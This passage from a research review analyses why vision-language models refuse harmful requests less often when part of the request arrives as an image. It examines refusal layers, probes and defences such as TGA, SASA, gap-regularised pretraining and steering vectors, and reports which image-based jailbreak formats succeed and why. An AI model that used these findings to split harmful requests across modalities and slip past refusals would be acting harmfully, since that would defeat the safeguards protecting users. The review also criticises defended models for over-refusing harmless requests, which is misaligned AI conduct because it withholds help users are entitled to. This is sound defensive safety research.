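TGA recovers between 53% and 77% of the language model's defence rate on captions. That rate was already low, so the model still gives a toxic answer for about four fifths of the images. Ordinary LLaVA training that started from a language model with extra safety training gave defence rates of only 3% to 11% on the same images, so the alignment step seems to matter more than the strength of the text safety.

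Some of the retrieved texts were harmful, but TGA probably doesn't detect harm from those texts alone. Giving the texts to LLaVA-1.5 did not improve it much, and even without them TGA did better than LLaVA-1.5.

The paper's evaluation is harder to defend. In one example, TGA refuses to describe a man in a leather jacket drinking beer, while the other models describe him, and the paper presents the refusal as a success. TGA's scores on general picture tests stayed comparable to LLaVA's, but those tests contain few pictures that look dangerous, so they would not reveal this kind of over-refusal.

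TGA aligns images with captions at every layer, including those outside the band. Its success supports the claim that text-like image activations restore some refusals, but not the narrower claim that the timing of their arrival causes the problem. Testing the narrower claim would require applying TGA's loss only inside the band and then only outside it.

### HiddenDetect and the delayed refusal signal

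Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, score every layer instead of looking for a single activation layer. They build a vector r with one entry for each word piece in the vocabulary, set to 1 for 20 pieces linked to refusal and 0 for the rest. The score at layer l is

F_l = cos(h_l · W, r)

where h_l is the last prompt token's activation and W is the output matrix. The list contains "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "illegal", "criminal" and "deadly". A high score can therefore mean that the model is about to refuse or that it is processing a criminal topic, two things that a researcher studying refusal would want to keep apart.

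Jiang and colleagues choose layers by averaging F at each layer over six unsafe prompts and over six safe ones, then subtracting the safe average from the unsafe one. They keep the layers from the first to the last at which this difference exceeds its value at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, that gives layers 16 to 29, with the clearest separation at 22 to 24. The detector computes the area under the F curve over the selected range and flags an input if the area exceeds a threshold.

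In a comparison of harmful requests with and without generated pictures, the refusal signal peaked later for indirect requests, such as jailbreaks, than for direct ones. It peaked later still when a generated picture carried part of the request. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later.

This is the clearest evidence for a delay, but direct requests accompanied by a matching picture kept a strong signal throughout the layers. The presence of an image alone therefore did not cause the delay in this experiment. The delay seems to occur when the model has to work out the request. Typing the whole padlock question and attaching the photograph should produce an early signal, while uploading the photograph with "list the steps for this activity" should produce a late one. The later peaks were also lower, so the experiment does not distinguish a late signal from a weak one.

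The table gives AUROC for detecting unsafe inputs.

| Test | LLaVA-1.6-7B | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, text | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| FigStep instructions as text | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| MM-SafetyBench, images with text | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| FigStep instructions as images | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |

FigStep prompts tell the model to fill in a numbered list whose harmful title appears as text in an image. The harmless inputs for both image tests come from MM-Vet, a general set of questions about images on topics such as equations and paintings. A detector could distinguish the harmful inputs from the harmless ones by their format, which probably helps explain the near-perfect score of 0.997. The 12 prompts used to choose the layers include several in the same style as the test sets, so the layer choice may be partly tuned to those sets. XSTest is a fairer test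 because its safe prompts share alarming words with its unsafe ones. The score for LLaVA on XSTest is 0.868.

The detector's performance depends heavily on which layers it uses. On FigStep images, its AUROC was 0.830 with layers 16 to 29, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502 with only the layers outside 16 to 29.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether these layers affect behaviour. They multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1 and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that contain alarming words, each paired with an unrelated harmless picture. Refusals rose from 33 to 47, and to 49 with a factor of 1.2. They did not scale layers outside this range, so the result shows that layers 16 to 29 affect refusal, but not that they affect it more than other layers do.

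### Copying later activations into earlier layers

If image meaning arrives too late to trigger refusal, moving it to earlier layers should help. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) try this in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (SASA). They argue that a model's safety layers come early, its understanding of the input matures in the middle layers, and its later layers turn that understanding into words.

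To find the safety layers, they took 100 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench that a model had refused. They switched off one attention head at a time and measured how far the main direction of the final-layer activations turned. They dropped any head that also ranked highly on ordinary picture questions. Most of the remaining heads were in early layers. Switching off the top five raised attack success on previously refused requests by 59 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 points in MiniGPT-v2. The average rise across three models was 47 points, which implies a rise of only about 15 points for the third, Qwen-VL.

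The method may favour early heads regardless of what they do, because removing a head at layer 3 changes the input to every later layer. Comparing with ordinary questions reduces this bias. A further comparison with five randomly chosen early heads would show how much of the rise is specific to safety.

The evidence for later understanding comes from t-SNE plots of the last token. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in the early layers, formed separate clusters around layer 15 and mixed again in deeper layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model separates harmful from harmless inputs in the middle layers but loses the distinction on the way to the output. But their own probe reads the output scores and still detects most harmful inputs, and Wei and colleagues found that linear probes remained nearly perfect in the deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The information therefore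 apparently survives in the deep layers, even though it no longer shows up in a two-dimensional plot.

SASA runs the model up to a later layer f, goes back to an earlier layer s, and replaces each token's activation there with

new activation at s = [(h_s · h_f) / (h_f · h_f)] · h_f

This projection keeps only the part of the earlier activation, h_s, that points along the later one, h_f. For example, if h_s is (2, 1) and h_f is (3, 3), the new activation is (1.5, 1.5). In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, s is layer 13 and f is layer 15. In Qwen-VL, they are layers 17 and 18. The layers in each pair are very close together, even though the method is based on a gap between the layers that trigger refusal and the later layers where the model understands the image. Wang and colleagues chose the safety layer nearest to f because activations from distant layers are harder to combine.

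A logistic-regression probe then reads the model's output scores and refuses any input it rates as more than 50% likely to be harmful. With this combination, attack success on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 97.9% to 0.6% on MM-SafetyBench and from 93.4% to 5.3% on VLGuard, whose harmful and harmless requests come from the same source. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, it fell from 97.2% to zero and from 82.9% to 8.3%, respectively, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell by less than two points.

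These figures don't test the timing explanation, because the refusals come from the probe. If making image meaning available earlier fixed the refusal trigger, the model would refuse more often on its own, but the paper doesn't report those refusals separately. On LLaVA-1.5, the probe identified 97.5% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks without the copying step and 99.4% with it. Copying helped far more on VLGuard, where it raised the rate from 59.2% to 94.4%.

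A reversed version of the copy makes the timing explanation look even weaker. Wang and colleagues also used layer 15 to modify layer 17 in LLaVA-1.5, which cannot make meaning arrive earlier. The probe still detected 91.5% of harmful inputs on VLGuard, but it wrongly flagged 29% of MM-Vet's harmless questions, compared with 4% for the intended direction. Overall accuracy was 95.7% in the reverse direction and 98.5% in the intended one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing the activations in a way that suits the probe, and a smaller part from the direction of the copy.

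### A refusal signal that arrives and then fades

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* gives the most detailed layer-by-layer record, and it does not show a simple delay. The experiments used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and measured the refusal signal with a direction v computed from text:

refusal strength = (h − average harmless text activation) · v / |v|²

An average harmless text prompt scores 0 and an average harmful one scores 1. The images contained typed words. For the combined inputs, the researchers split each request between text and image, for example into "How can I make the thing in the image?" and a picture of the word "bomb".

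When the whole request came in one format, the refusal strength stayed above 0.9 after layer 16, and the model refused about 97% of harmful inputs. When the request was split between text and an image, the refusal strength rose to a text-like level of about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped sharply and recovered only to about 0.7, which is the fading pattern from the first table. The model refused these split requests 78.9% of the time.

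Part of the early peak could come from the presence of an image and not from harm. The formula subtracts the average of harmless text, so if images in general push activations along v, a harmless combined input would also score well above 0 at layer 12. Plotting harmless inputs of the same format would show whether this happens.

The same study measured how similar each input's activations were to those of the written request. For the combined inputs, the cosine similarity dipped to about 0.80 between layers 5 and 17, then recovered to about 0.90. Refusal strength therefore peaked while overall similarity was low, and was lower after similarity recovered. This fits poorly with Xu and colleagues' use of overall similarity to explain why the safety layers fail.

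Adding a small push along the text refusal direction at layers 15 to 17, just after the signal collapses, restored most of the refusals:

| Strength of the push | Harmful text-and-image requests refused | Harmless ones answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 88.8% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 88.8% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 74.8% |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 32.4% |

At the smallest strength, the model refuses 13 percentage points more of the harmful requests but no more of the harmless ones. It would not respond so selectively if it had lost all trace of the harm by layer 15, so the signal there is more likely to be too weak than missing.

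The results above are for typed words. When the researchers replaced the words with generated pictures, the similarity to text fell from about 0.7 to 0.6 between layers 15 and 27. If image meaning arrived late, the similarity should have risen in those layers. Generated pictures also lose some of the request's content, which may account for part of the fall.

### Choosing a layer where images and captions agree

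A probe can read layers other than those that trigger refusal. Verma and colleagues trained their classifier at layer 22 of Molmo-7B, where the cosine of matching images and captions exceeded that of mismatched ones by the most. Subtracting the mismatched cosine corrects the main weakness in the similarity measure of Xu and colleagues. Suppose matching pairs have a cosine of 0.60 and mismatched pairs 0.55 at one layer, and 0.50 and 0.20 at another. The plain cosine of matching pairs is higher at the first layer, where every image resembles every caption. The score of Verma and colleagues is higher at the second (0.30 against 0.05), where the activations reflect what each picture shows.

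The classifier detected an average of 88.3% of harmful inputs across 11 image benchmarks, and 95.4% on the six that don't disguise the text. VLMGuard, another detector trained on the same examples, reached 88.7% on those six, so good training data accounts for much of the performance.

The evidence that layer choice matters comes from text. In Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier tested on four toxicity datasets was 73.4% accurate at layer 57, which had the highest selection score across languages, 68.3% at layer 75, 64.4% at layer 10, and 59.1% at the last layer. Verma and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for images. Their selection score uses ordinary pictures without harm labels, so a layer that distinguishes a shed from a dog need not be the best one for distinguishing a burglary from a lost key.

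*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* compared this detector, OMNIGUARD, with its own method. The table shows refusals of harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench and on HoliSafe, another set of image-and-text requests, and accuracy on OmniBench, a set of ordinary questions that combine pictures and sound. Each cell gives the figure without OMNIGUARD, then with it.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench refusals | HoliSafe refusals | OmniBench accuracy |
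|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 75.1%, 88.0% | 48.2%, 69.0% | 40.4%, 19.6% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 89.0%, 86.4% | 77.4%, 78.0% | 31.2%, 28.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 56.3%, 90.8% | 54.8%, 54.0% | 39.1%, 38.6% |

In MiniCPM-o the detector blocks far more of one benchmark and none of the other, which suggests that it learned features of particular datasets. In Qwen2.5-Omni it halves accuracy on ordinary questions, probably by refusing many of them. Even if the rival's method was imperfectly tuned, the results show that a probe can fail on new data at a layer where images and captions agree.

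### Reading harm and governing refusal

The layer where a probe works best may not be the layer that controls refusal, because a probe can use information in an activation that no later layer acts on. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this point and tests it inside the vision encoder, before the image reaches the language model. Steering along a safety direction in the encoder's early layers could strongly raise or lower refusals. In the later layers, steering had less effect and scaling the activations had more. A direction that separates safe from unsafe images at one depth may therefore give little control over refusal at that depth.

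Text models show a related split. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 and least alike in layers 20 to 28, and finds a similar pattern in five model families. A probe at layer 12 would tend to pick up both directions. At layer 24, a harmfulness probe and a refusal probe could give different answers to the same request, so a researcher would have to choose which to train.

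*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also measures harm detection and refusal separately in text models. It trains probes to detect harm from what each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to the activation, and measures how much those additions favour refusal words. Across 18 pairs of base models and their chat versions, post-training concentrated the feed-forward parts' contribution to refusal in the late layers. This is a problem for the timing explanation, because if late layers still produce the refusal, an image whose meaning arrives in the middle layers should have time to cause one. The explanation holds only if the late layers produce a refusal that earlier layers have already determined.

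For vision-language models, the evidence on which layers matter most comes from interventions, and the differences are small. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* applied its defence to different ranges of layers:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, attack success | 26.8% (1–12) | 21.7% (16–24) | 23.8% (25–35) |
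| Qwen2.5-VL, attack success | 12.1% (1–9) | 11.5% (10–18) | 13.8% (19–26) |

The best range matched the layers that a separate causal analysis had identified, but in Qwen2.5-VL the early layers were only 0.6 points worse. If a sharply defined band of layers triggered refusal, the difference should be much larger.

Layer numbers can be compared only within one model, and fine-tuning can shift them even there. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-v2, the layer at which understanding matured moved from 15 to 12, and the safety layer they used moved from 13 to 6. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna are built on different language models, so the layer bands that Xu and colleagues found in one cannot be used to confirm the range that Jiang and colleagues found in the other.

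| Model | Layers linked to refusal or safety | Layers where image meaning is available |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Safety heads mostly early, layer 13 used by Wang and colleagues | Objects readable from question tokens only from the middle-to-late layers (Venhoff and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Best defence at 10–18 in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* | Objects readable at every layer of the 7B model (Venhoff and colleagues) |
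| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Steering at 15–17 restores refusals | Text-like refusal signal already high at layer 12 |

LLaVA-1.5 fits the timing explanation, but the two newer models do not. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identifies pictured objects early, yet Li and colleagues found that it refuses harmful scenes much less often than the same intents in writing. The model may still recognise an act, such as a burglary, later than it recognises an object, such as a pair of bolt cutters, and that delay could explain some of the gap. One could test this by training a probe for the depicted act at each layer of Qwen2.5-VL, copying the activations from the layer where the probe first succeeds into the earlier layers, and counting how often the model then refuses.

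## Whether closing the gap restores refusal

Vision-language models have a gap between their image and text activations, and many of them refuse less often when a request comes with an image. The gap may cause the weaker refusals, or both may have another cause, such as a weak language model or a shortage of harmful images in training. Researchers have studied this by comparing the gap with safety across models, editing the activations of trained models, and training models to have a smaller gap.

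### Gap size and unsafe answers across models

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, compared the size of the gap in several models with how often those models gave unsafe answers. They measured the gap with the modality integration rate (MIR), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024:

MIR = log [sum over layers of FID(image tokens, text tokens)]

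The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two clouds of points by their centres and their spreads. In one dimension it equals (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², so two clouds with the same centre still differ if one is wider. Before computing it, the researchers rescaled each layer's activations so that text tokens had an average norm of 1, and removed outliers. They used 100 image–prompt pairs per model.

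The unsafe rate is the share of answers that a judge model, Beaver-dam-7B, rated as harmful. The questions were 750 harmful prompts from HADES, each with a matching photograph from a web search. The unsafe rate had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap measured after fine-tuning, and 0.78 with the gap measured after pretraining, the earlier stage, which trains only the projector. The two gap measurements had a correlation of 0.93 with each other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gap arises in pretraining and persists.

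| Checkpoint | MIR after pretraining | MIR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.69 | 2.71 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 2.69 | 2.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.35 | 3.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 3.35 | 3.81 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| Yang and colleagues' own model | 2.27 | 1.85 |

LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. Yang and colleagues refer to five models, presumably those in the first five rows of the table, although their text also names MiniGPT-4, which the table omits.

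With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.98. The points are also not independent. The two 7B checkpoints share one pretrained projector and the two 13B checkpoints share another, so the pretraining gap takes only three different values. The 13B models also have a stronger language model. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-13B carried out about half as many harmful requests with pictures as the 7B version, and the better language model could explain that regardless of the gap's size.

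### A penalty on the gap during pretraining

Yang and colleagues then changed the gap by adding a penalty on the distance between image and text tokens during LLaVA's pretraining stage. In this stage, the projector learns from image–caption pairs while the vision encoder and the language model stay frozen. They left the later fine-tuning as it was. They named the method REGAP, but Guo and colleagues' later correction has the same name, so "gap-regularised pretraining" is clearer.

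MIR itself would make a poor penalty, because it needs a matrix square root that is slow and numerically unstable. They used squared distances instead:

penalty = (1/mn) · sum over all pairs of |v_a − t_b|²

total loss = captioning loss + α · penalty

Here v_a is one of the m image tokens and t_b is one of the n text tokens, both at the input of the language model. The raw penalty is much larger than the captioning loss, so the factor α scales it down to the same size during a warm-up period and then stays fixed.

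Yang and colleagues describe this as fine-grained matching between the modalities. The formula does something coarser, because an average over all pairs splits exactly into three parts:

penalty = |image centre − text centre|² + spread of image tokens + spread of text tokens

The spread is the average squared distance of the tokens from their own centre. The word vectors are frozen, so training can lower the penalty only by moving the image tokens towards the centre of the caption's words and bringing them closer together. If two text tokens sit at 0 and 2 on a line and two image tokens at 5 and 7, the penalty is 27, which is 25 for the squared distance between the centres plus 1 for each spread. It is smallest when both image tokens sit at 1, which makes them indistinguishable. The captioning loss works against that collapse because the model still has to describe the picture. But the penalty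 doesn't pull the patch that shows the padlock towards the word "padlock", so it closes the gap in position without directly aligning the directions of concepts.

The penalty probably shortens the image vectors as well. In the unmodified model, image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from one another. Text tokens point in widely different directions, so distances this large require image vectors much longer than text vectors. A control that penalized only length would have shown whether the safety gains require image tokens to be near text or only to be shorter.

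### How much safety came back

The next table gives unsafe rates in per cent. Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, received text only and serves as the target. SimCLIP replaces the vision encoder with one trained to resist manipulated images.

| Test | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With the penalty | With the penalty and SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated pictures | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 | 47.3 |
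| HADES, pixels optimised for attack | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 | 29.1 |
| HADES, web photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 | 38.5 |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 29.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, typed words | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 | 16.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 44.0 |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 | 33.5 |

The penalty lowered the average by 5.6 points, about 15% of the difference between LLaVA and Vicuna. The gains came almost entirely from HADES, where the written prompt already states the harm. The three HADES rates fell by 11 points on average, and the other four by less than 2. Shrinking the gap hardly helped on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, where the harm is in the picture. However, the text-only figures for those two benchmarks are a doubtful target, because their written prompts are harmless without the picture.

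SimCLIP alone reached an average of 44.2%, and a similar encoder, RobustCLIP, reached 43.9%. Both were slightly better than the penalty, although neither is designed to close the gap. Liu and colleagues' correction reached 45.2%. MoCa, which does aim for closer alignment by adding modules to every layer, matched the penalty on web photographs but had no effect on optimised pixels. Combining SimCLIP with the penalty cut the average by 16.9 points, more than the sum of their separate reductions. Yang and colleagues write that such combinations match the safety of text-only models on every benchmark, but their table shows 33.5% for the combination and 12.4% for the text-only model.

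In ShareGPT4V, which the researchers trained on a quarter of its usual data, the average fell from 39.5% to 30.6%. MiniGPT-4 improved most, from 54.4% to 30.1%, but only on HADES, because it could not follow the instructions in the other benchmarks.

The gap alone does not determine the unsafe rate. LLaVA with the penalty has the smallest gap in the table of checkpoints, 1.85 after fine-tuning, and gave unsafe answers to 52.0% of the HADES prompts with web photographs. ShareGPT4V has the same architecture and a larger gap of 2.53, but its unsafe rate was lower, at 47.2%.

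The penalty's placement also mattered. On the web photographs, applying it at the first three layers gave 63.2% and at the last layer 63.5%, compared with 52.0% at the input. On the generated pictures, both variants did slightly worse than no penalty. Applying it during fine-tuning could make the model collapse and produce no useful output, and even a very small α barely improved safety. Measuring the gap for these variants would show whether they failed to shrink it or shrank it without any benefit.

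LLaVA's general abilities changed little. Its scores fell on eight of ten benchmarks, most by less than two points. The largest drop, from 58.2 to 55.6, was on questions that require reading text in pictures. No other model was tested, and these general benchmarks do not measure whether LLaVA refuses more harmless requests that look dangerous.

The gap-regularised pretraining experiment is much stronger evidence than the correlation, because the two LLaVA models it compares share the same data, components and fine-tuning recipe. It shows that changing the projector can restore some refusals without any safety examples. However, the position, spread and length of the image activations all change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

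### Carrying the response to harmful text over to images

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* edits activations instead of training the model. In its pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the words expressed the harm, and to 53.3% when only the image did. In paired questions with the same picture, harmful wording also moved the activations further towards refusal.

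The researchers then looked for a vector that would carry this effect over to risky images. At each layer,

v = mean activation of harmful-text requests the model refused − mean activation of risky image requests it answered

and they added v to every token position of new inputs at that layer. They measured the effect with a refusal score, R = log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that the answer starts with a refusal word. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, raises R by 2.2.

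Many of these vectors made Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B refuse risky image requests they had previously answered, but most also pushed the models towards refusing harmless questions about images. At layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma 3 12B, the effect was much larger on risky inputs than on harmless ones. Both layers come just before what the researchers call refusal layers (19–30 in Qwen and 20–48 in Gemma), where adding a plain refusal direction changes the output most. They interpret the early vector as "safety awareness", a signal that makes later layers examine the request, rather than a command to refuse.

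A further step, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), adjusts the chosen vector while the model's weights stay fixed. The training objective keeps the vector's effect on 300 risky inputs from VLSBench at or above its starting level, and reduces its effect on 217 harmless questions from MM-Vet, a general image benchmark. It applies both conditions to the activations in a refusal layer and to the output probabilities.

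The table shows the share of unsafe answers on three tests and the scores on two general tests. In SIUO, the text and the picture are each harmless alone but risky together.

| Model and vector | SIUO | VLSBench | FigStep | MM-Vet score | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unmodified | 46.7% | 34.1% | 28.6% | 64.4 | 2390 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ShiftDC | 42.5% | 35.1% | 22.8% | 63.6 | 2332 |
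| Qwen3-VL-8B, raw vector | 25.1% | 3.9% | 12.6% | 64.7 | 2371 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, adjusted vector | 19.8% | 1.5% | 8.2% | 65.0 | 2389 |
| Gemma 3 12B, unmodified | 68.9% | 69.4% | 31.8% | 62.8 | 2111 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ShiftDC | 57.5% | 65.1% | 19.6% | 59.1 | 1479 |
| Gemma 3 12B, raw vector | 11.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 56.0 | 2002 |
| Gemma 3 12B, adjusted vector | 23.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 62.3 | 2084 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the raw vector accounts for most of the safety gain. In Gemma, the raw vector blocks the most attacks but clearly reduces ability, and the adjustment recovers the ability scores but loses some of the safety. ShiftDC barely helps either model on VLSBench, perhaps because its captions describe the scene without stating the harm.

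The effect on harmless inputs looks small, but the tests are favourable. The adjustment uses the same 217 MM-Vet questions that produce the MM-Vet score. The MME score, which comes from separate questions, barely moved. On SIUO, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 34% to 61% in Gemma, so the models do not refuse everything. But every SIUO case is meant to be risky. In one example that the paper presents as a success, a user asks about swapping parts of a pistol in a photograph, and the steered Qwen model declines to help with any weapon, even for maintenance. It might also refuse to help a man open his own padlock with bolt cutters.

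The vector can also work on a benchmark it was not built from. When the researchers built it from SIUO instead, only 3.2% of Qwen's answers and 2.7% of Gemma's on VLSBench were still unsafe. On the part of HoliSafe that pairs harmless text with unsafe images, however, attack success fell only to about 64% in both models. The researchers scored HoliSafe by matching refusal phrases, so a safe answer without such a phrase counts as a successful attack.

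The meaning of the vector v is less clear, because it is the difference between two groups that vary in wording, topic, the model's response and possibly whether there is an image. If the harmful-text requests came without images, adding v would both push towards refusal and undo part of the modality shift. The comparison methods do not include a random vector of the same length.

Results like these show that the later layers can still produce a refusal when an image is present, but they do not show that the missing vector caused the original failure. Adding a refusal direction also makes a text model refuse harmless requests, even though answering them was not a failure.

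### Three explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Harmfulness score from a text-trained probe | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced activations | Shifts or separates poorly with any image, even a blank one, and recovers when the displacement is undone | Falls with any image and returns when the displacement is undone, without safety examples |
| Too little safety training on images | Intact for harmful text with a blank image, possibly weak for harmful pictures | Falls mainly when the harm is in the picture, and returns after training on harmful pictures of similar kinds |
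| Harm recognised but not acted on | Stays high while the model answers | Low, and returns after a push towards refusal or a prompt to consider the harm |

The best support for displaced activations as the explanation comes from blank pictures. They contain no harmful content that the model could miss, but they led LLaVA-1.5-7B to comply with most of the harmful questions in Liu and colleagues' tests. Gap-regularised pretraining also fits this explanation, since it helped most when the harm was in the text and the picture was only a disturbance. Guo and colleagues' shift subtraction fits too, since it restored refusals with a vector that had no refusal component at the layer where they applied it.

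The explanation works less well when the harm is in the image. The penalty left FigStep at 58.8%. The explanation also fits newer models poorly, because a blank image makes Qwen3-VL-2B refuse more often. There is little evidence about probes. Yang and colleagues report no probe scores, and Guo and colleagues measure separation by refusal rather than by harm.

Guo and colleagues argue that too little safety training on images cannot fully explain why models fail to refuse requests given as images, because the models they study already refuse the same requests in text. But their comparison with safety training partly supports this explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on VLGuard's safety examples, and separately trained it on SPA-VL, a set of preferred and rejected answers to image requests.

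| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Image attacks | MM-SafetyBench | Video attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.1% | 76.8% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned on VLGuard | 34.1% | 36.2% | 72.8% |
| Preference training on SPA-VL | 63.2% | 67.4% | 88.6% |
| Adaptive shift correction | 17.1% | 14.2% | 34.0% |

Safety training on images made attacks through images less successful, but the benefit did not carry over to video, where both trained models did worse than the original. The explanation predicts this pattern. The shift correction did better in every column, but its shift vector comes from the same benchmark as the image and video attacks, and the safety training did not use that benchmark.

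The same shortage could explain why Li and colleagues found weaker refusals of harmful pictures in natively multimodal models too. The blank-picture effect is harder to explain this way, unless the claim is that developers do too little safety training with any image present. That broader claim fits nearly everything, including displacement, so it has little predictive power. Text-guided alignment and gap-regularised pretraining restored some refusals without harmful images, so such images are not always necessary.

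**Harm recognised but not acted on.** In the safety-awareness study, researchers read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failed answers, half on VLSBench and half on SIUO. Of these, 37% ignored the dangerous element. For example, when a user sent a picture of a woman pointing a gun at a man and asked how to make a message clear "in a high-pressure situation", the model gave ordinary communication advice. The other 63% dealt with the risky element but raised no concern about it.

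The 63% does not establish this explanation, because a model can name a pistol without judging a request harmful. The paper calls these cases a failure to see the safety implication. The 37% is just as ambiguous, because an answer can leave out something that the activations contain. A harmfulness probe on the same 200 inputs would help separate the cases.

V-DEAL has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues found that six models labelled harmful videos with 81–96% accuracy, but that higher accuracy was not associated with fewer successful attacks. Prompting the models to weigh the visual evidence restored refusals almost completely. The models may have already recognised the harm, or they may have judged it only when the prompt told them to.

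The attention measurements in the safety-awareness study suggest instead that the model barely registers harm in pictures. At the refusal layers, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention that went to text tokens, while harmful parts of the picture received 3.0% of the attention that went to image tokens. But a picture has hundreds of tokens, and a gun may fill only a few. If the gun covers 3% of the picture, 3.0% of the attention is its proportional share. Dividing each figure by the number of tokens involved would make the comparison fair.

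Wei and colleagues make the strongest case that a model can recognize harm and still not refuse, but only for harm stated in text. Their correction worked less well when the harm was only in the picture, where the model may sometimes miss it.

The explanations are compatible. A shortage of training examples concerns how the model was trained, while displacement and unused recognition describe its state when it answers. Training with few harmful images might well produce a model that represents the burglary in the photograph but has never linked it to refusing. Fine-tuning on harmful images would then create that link without teaching the model anything new about harm. Measuring harmfulness scores before and after fine-tuning would test this, because the scores should already be high at the start.

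### Why refusal and probe scores can change separately

Adding a fixed vector to every image's activation leaves the order of a linear probe's scores at that layer unchanged, just as recentring does. Refusal can change a great deal, because the later layers do not respond in proportion to the size of the push. Suppose that the model refuses when a score exceeds 3:

| | Harmful photographs | Harmless photographs | AUROC | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
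|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.5, 1.5 | 2, 0 | 0.75 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Plus 2 | 4.5, 3.5 | 4, 2 | 0.75 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Attack success falls from 100% to zero, and the probe is no better at telling the photographs apart.

A probe's scores at a later layer may improve, since the layers in between can respond more strongly to harmful inputs, as they did after Guo and colleagues subtracted the shift. Better scores don't necessarily mean that the probe has become better at detecting harm. If it reads a refusal direction, its scores rise because the model is now about to refuse, and the probe adds little to what the answer would reveal.

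A researcher can make a harmfulness probe work better on images by recentring the image activations, moving the probe's threshold or retraining it on photographs. All three use copies of the activations, so they don't change the model's computation or its refusals. The better probe protects users only if the developer connects it to something, such as a filter that blocks the model's answer.

In contrastive models such as CLIP, the effect of closing the gap depends on how the activations are used. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction accounts for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centres across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. Removing each vector's component along this direction improved search over a mixed pool of images and captions, where the gap had caused candidates to be ranked by modality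 first and meaning second. The same removal lowered accuracy by 2.1 points when the model chose a label for a picture.

The loss in labelling has an exact explanation when the edit subtracts a fixed offset from the picture. Let x be the picture's vector, t_c the text vector for label c, u the gap direction and k the average image component along it. Then

new score for label c = x · t_c − k · (u · t_c)

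The last term differs from label to label, so the edit favours some labels over others. It changed 27% of the predictions, and somewhat more of these went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A harmfulness probe has one weight vector, so the same edit only moves its threshold. If a classifier has a separate weight vector for each kind of harm, the edit could change which kind it assigns to an image.

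These models do not write answers or refuse, so the comparison is only an analogy. A direct test would compare the two pretrained versions of LLaVA, with and without the gap penalty, before fine-tuning. The language model is frozen during pretraining, so both versions have the same text activations and can share one probe trained on text. Any difference in the probe's AUROC on the same harmful and harmless photographs would have to come from the projector.
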